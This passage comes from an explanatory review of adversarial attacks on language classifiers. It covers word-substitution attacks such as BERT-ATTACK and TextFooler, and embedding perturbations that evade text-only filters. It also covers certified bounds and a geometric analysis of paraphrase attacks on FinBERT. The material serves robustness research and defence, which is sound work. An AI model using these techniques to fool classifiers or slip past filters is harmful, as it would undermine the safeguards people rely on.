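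Miyato and colleagues' results don't show how well norm-ball training protects a word-level LSTM against substitutions. An experiment on a much larger model comes closer to testing this. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on six tasks in succession, ranging from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines.

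One component of their method, norm-ball training, moves the embeddings of each text in a quarter of every training batch by one gradient step, with a limit of 0.1 for the whole text. Liu and colleagues froze the embedding table and trained only small added modules. Freezing the table also stops the model from weakening the perturbations by lengthening its word vectors, which Miyato and colleagues prevented with normalisation.

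The norm-ball component raised the average score under five attacks from 37.47 to 43.23, but raised the average on ordinary test inputs only from 55.21 to 55.90. The score is accuracy for the four classification tasks and a measure of overlap with a reference text for the two writing tasks. Four of the attacks perturb embeddings, and the fifth changes the text by replacing or misspelling 10% of the words in classification tasks and 5% in writing tasks.

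Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 5.76 points over all five attacks. A gain of 7.2 points on each of the four embedding attacks and none on the text attack would produce the same average. Their result is therefore good evidence that training on embedding perturbations protects against them, but weak evidence that it protects against changed words.

The average score on ordinary inputs varied irregularly with the size of the ball. It was 55.90 with a budget of 0.10, 53.87 with 0.15, and 56.66 with 0.30. Training without perturbations gave 55.21, and perturbations in random directions gave 55.14. The direction of the perturbation evidently matters here too, but these figures are little help in choosing its size.

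Another defence makes close vectors identical. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) describes *sequence squeezing*, a defence for recurrent classifiers that detect malware from the sequence of system functions a program calls. It groups functions with similar embeddings and replaces each one with a representative of its group, without retraining the classifier. For example, an attacker might replace `HttpSendRequestA()`, which the classifier associates with malicious programs, with `HttpSendRequestW()`. The defence treats both calls as the same, so the switch doesn't change the classifier's input.

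With this and other defences, Rosenberg and colleagues reduced the success rate of such attacks from 99.9% to 15%. They leave text for future work. Sentiment analysis would be harder, since Jia and colleagues found that merging similar words can put "good" and "bad" in one group.

### The same attack on LSTMs and transformers

Many of these weaknesses could in principle come from the LSTM's memory, which carries the effect of one changed word forward to every later word. Transformers instead use *self-attention*, which computes each word's new vector as a weighted average of information from all the words in the text.

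Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, found self-attentive models more robust to adversarial attack than recurrent ones, and gave a theoretical explanation for the difference. But self-attentive models can still be fooled. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, successfully attacked BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network with the same word-substitution method, TextFooler.

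*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) allows a closer comparison because it reports figures for targets including both LSTM-based models and BERT-Large, a version of BERT with more parameters. The attack uses a BERT model to suggest replacement words. In the third task below, MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the LSTM-based model is ESIM. The "answers lost" column gives the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

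| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Answers lost | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 10.2% | 88.6% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | BERT-Large | 98.2% | 12.4% | 87.4% | 2.9% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 4.7% |
| Yelp | BERT-Large | 97.9% | 8.2% | 91.6% | 4.1% |
| MNLI | ESIM | 76.2% | 9.6% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| MNLI | BERT-Large | 86.4% | 13.2% | 84.7% | 7.4% |

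BERT-Large kept slightly more of its correct answers on every task, but on IMDB the difference is about one percentage point. On MNLI, the attack had to change almost three times as large a share of the words to fool ESIM, the LSTM-based model, as to fool BERT-Large. *BERT-ATTACK* suggests that ESIM may be harder to fool because it encodes the two sentences separately. BERT-Large learned from far more text before training on these tasks, so its small advantage may not come from self-attention.

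The gap looks wider under Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack, which fooled their LSTM on Yelp reviews more than four times as often as it fooled the transformer Qwen2.5. PivotAttack can submit only 100 queries per text, so a transformer's errors may be almost as common as an LSTM's but take more queries to find. This is only one possible explanation, because the two experiments used different models and rules.

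The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that a BERT classifier's accuracy on one dataset fell from 78.0% to 58.2% under one word-substitution attack, A2T, and to 26.0% under another, TextFooler. Comparing an LSTM under one attack with a transformer under another would therefore reveal little about either design.

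Transformers are also vulnerable when the attacker perturbs embeddings directly. Gao and Oates added a single vector to every token's embedding and reduced BERT's accuracy to not far above chance. Small changes to embeddings can therefore cause large errors even in models without recurrent memory.

### How far apart the tokens are

In transformers, too, perturbations remain far from words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. They used the max norm, which counts only the coordinate that differs most. The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.106.

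Their certificates for BERT-tiny cover perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, or 3% to 7% of the smallest distance between two token embeddings. Even in that closest pair, a vector would have to move at least 0.015, half the distance and 7.5 times the largest certified perturbation, before the other token could become the nearest. The certificates therefore cover no token substitutions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

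At a budget of 0.002, Zhang and colleagues certified BERT-tiny's classification for 95 of 100 passages from film reviews. For GPT-2, a larger transformer that predicts the next token, they certified the prediction for 20 of 50 inputs. To carry the bounds through several layers, they approximate the network with a linear function, estimate the error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the estimate can still miss the worst case, so the certificates are not strict guarantees.

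They also compared a ball with a region built from paraphrases, which shows that the region's shape matters in a transformer too. BERT-tiny's first layer has two *attention heads*, components that each compute how much weight every token gives to the others. Within a ball of radius 0.002, both heads passed all the stability tests, so the tests did not distinguish between them.

Zhang and colleagues then took three sets of five paraphrases and tested the heads over the region spanned by each set. In one test, they checked whether a token's largest attention weight stayed on the same token throughout the region. The first head passed in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set, and the second in 0% to 57%. The heads also differed in how much their attention spread out. Stability in a small ball therefore predicted stability across paraphrases poorly, since paraphrases lie much further apart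 and in particular directions.

Liu and colleagues found that nearest-word decoding turned every perturbed vector back into its original token. They applied one gradient step with a budget of 0.1 to inputs from all six tasks, then replaced each perturbed vector with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it.

The vectors had barely moved, with an average shift per token of between 0.0013 in the two writing tasks, whose inputs are long, and 0.0075 in anger detection. Even at the position closest to changing, the original token's cosine similarity was 0.07 higher than that of any alternative. The perturbations still affect the model's internal calculations, but a filter that checks only the decoded text would miss them.

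In 2016, Miyato and colleagues could assume that an attacker had no access to the embedding layer, but anyone who downloads a model with openly released weights can feed vectors straight into it. Some people do this for ordinary reasons, such as *prompt tuning*, which adapts a model to a task by training a few vectors and placing them before the text's embeddings. Zhang and colleagues mention both prompt tuning and gradient attacks as sources of the continuous perturbations they study. An attacker who can only submit text to a hosted model still has to find words that fool it.

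### An ideal attacker and a list of paraphrases

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses the gap between an attacker who can move continuously and one who must choose from a finite list of texts. The attacker tries to change a classifier's answer by paraphrasing the text. A second model, the *reference model*, converts the original and the paraphrase into vectors, and the distance between these vectors must not exceed a budget $\eta$. The budget limits the change in meaning, as measured by the reference model, rather than the change in the classifier's word vectors.

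Text has no derivatives, so they describe changes near the original sentence with a vector $u$. In one version of the analysis, each coordinate of $u$ stands for one generated paraphrase. Setting one coordinate to 1 and the others to 0 gives that paraphrase, while other values mix the effects of several. For small changes, they approximate

$$\text{change in score} \approx a^\top u, \qquad (\text{reference distance})^2 \approx u^\top B u ,$$

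where $a$ contains the effect of each coordinate on the classifier's score, and the matrix $B$ describes how the reference model's vector moves. An ideal attacker can choose any $u$ within the budget, so the largest possible change is

$$\max_{u^\top B u \le \eta^2} |a^\top u| = \eta \sqrt{a^\top B^{-1} a} .$$

If $B$ is the identity matrix, this becomes $\eta\|a\|_2$, the familiar result for a gradient step with an $L_2$ budget. In general, the attacker gains most from directions that change the classifier's score a lot and the reference model's vector very little. If the score is $\gamma$ away from the threshold, the smallest budget that flips the answer is

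$$Z = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{a^\top B^{-1} a}} .$$

An invented example with two paraphrases shows how the ideal attacker can succeed where a real one fails. The score is 0.8 above the threshold. The first paraphrase lowers it by 0.5 and lies at a reference distance of 1. The second lowers it by 0.4 at a distance of only 0.2, in a perpendicular direction. Then

$$\sqrt{a^\top B^{-1} a} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{1^2} + \frac{0.4^2}{0.2^2}} \approx 2.06, \qquad Z \approx \frac{0.8}{2.06} \approx 0.39 .$$

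According to the formula, a budget of 0.39 is enough. But the best $u$ is about (0.09, 1.88), or a tenth of the first paraphrase plus almost twice the second. No sentence corresponds to that combination. An attacker limited to the two actual paraphrases can lower the score by at most 0.5 and fails at any budget.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the analysis on FinBERT, a version of BERT that classifies the sentiment of financial text. They sampled 200 sentences whose sentiment all annotators had agreed on and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. For 185 of these, they had usable paraphrases, with a median of 35 per sentence. The highest share of sentences flipped within the budgets they tried was:

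| Attacker | Sentences flipped |
|---|---|
| 4 random paraphrases | about 11% |
| 25 random paraphrases | about 31% |
| All available paraphrases | about 39% |
| Ideal attacker, by the linear formula | about 97% |

Part of the difference between 39% and 97% comes from the formula rather than from errors that a better search would find. When Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari moved the inputs continuously in the most damaging direction, the real change in score matched the formula's prediction for small budgets, then levelled off while the prediction kept growing. The formula therefore counts some sentences as vulnerable at budgets that wouldn't flip them even in continuous space.

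The rest comes from the paraphrases, few of which lie near the most damaging direction. Along that direction, the largest gap between usable paraphrases was typically 83% of the budget, even at the larger budgets. Adding paraphrases helps only slowly, because the number needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension. Covering 35 dimensions to within a tenth of a unit would take roughly $10^{35}$ candidates.

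A paraphrase that changes the classifier's answer proves that the classifier is vulnerable, provided the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, which another neural network checks here. If none of the paraphrases on the list changes the answer, one outside the list still might.

The formula was better at ranking sentences than at predicting the exact budget needed. When a paraphrase flipped one sentence within the median budget and none flipped another, $Z$ was lower for the flipped sentence about 91% of the time. Among sentences with at least one successful paraphrase, the rank correlation between $Z$ and the smallest successful budget was 0.58. That correlation covers 184 sentences, which is hard to reconcile with a 39% success rate on 185 sentences unless most of the flips required larger budgets than the search allowed.
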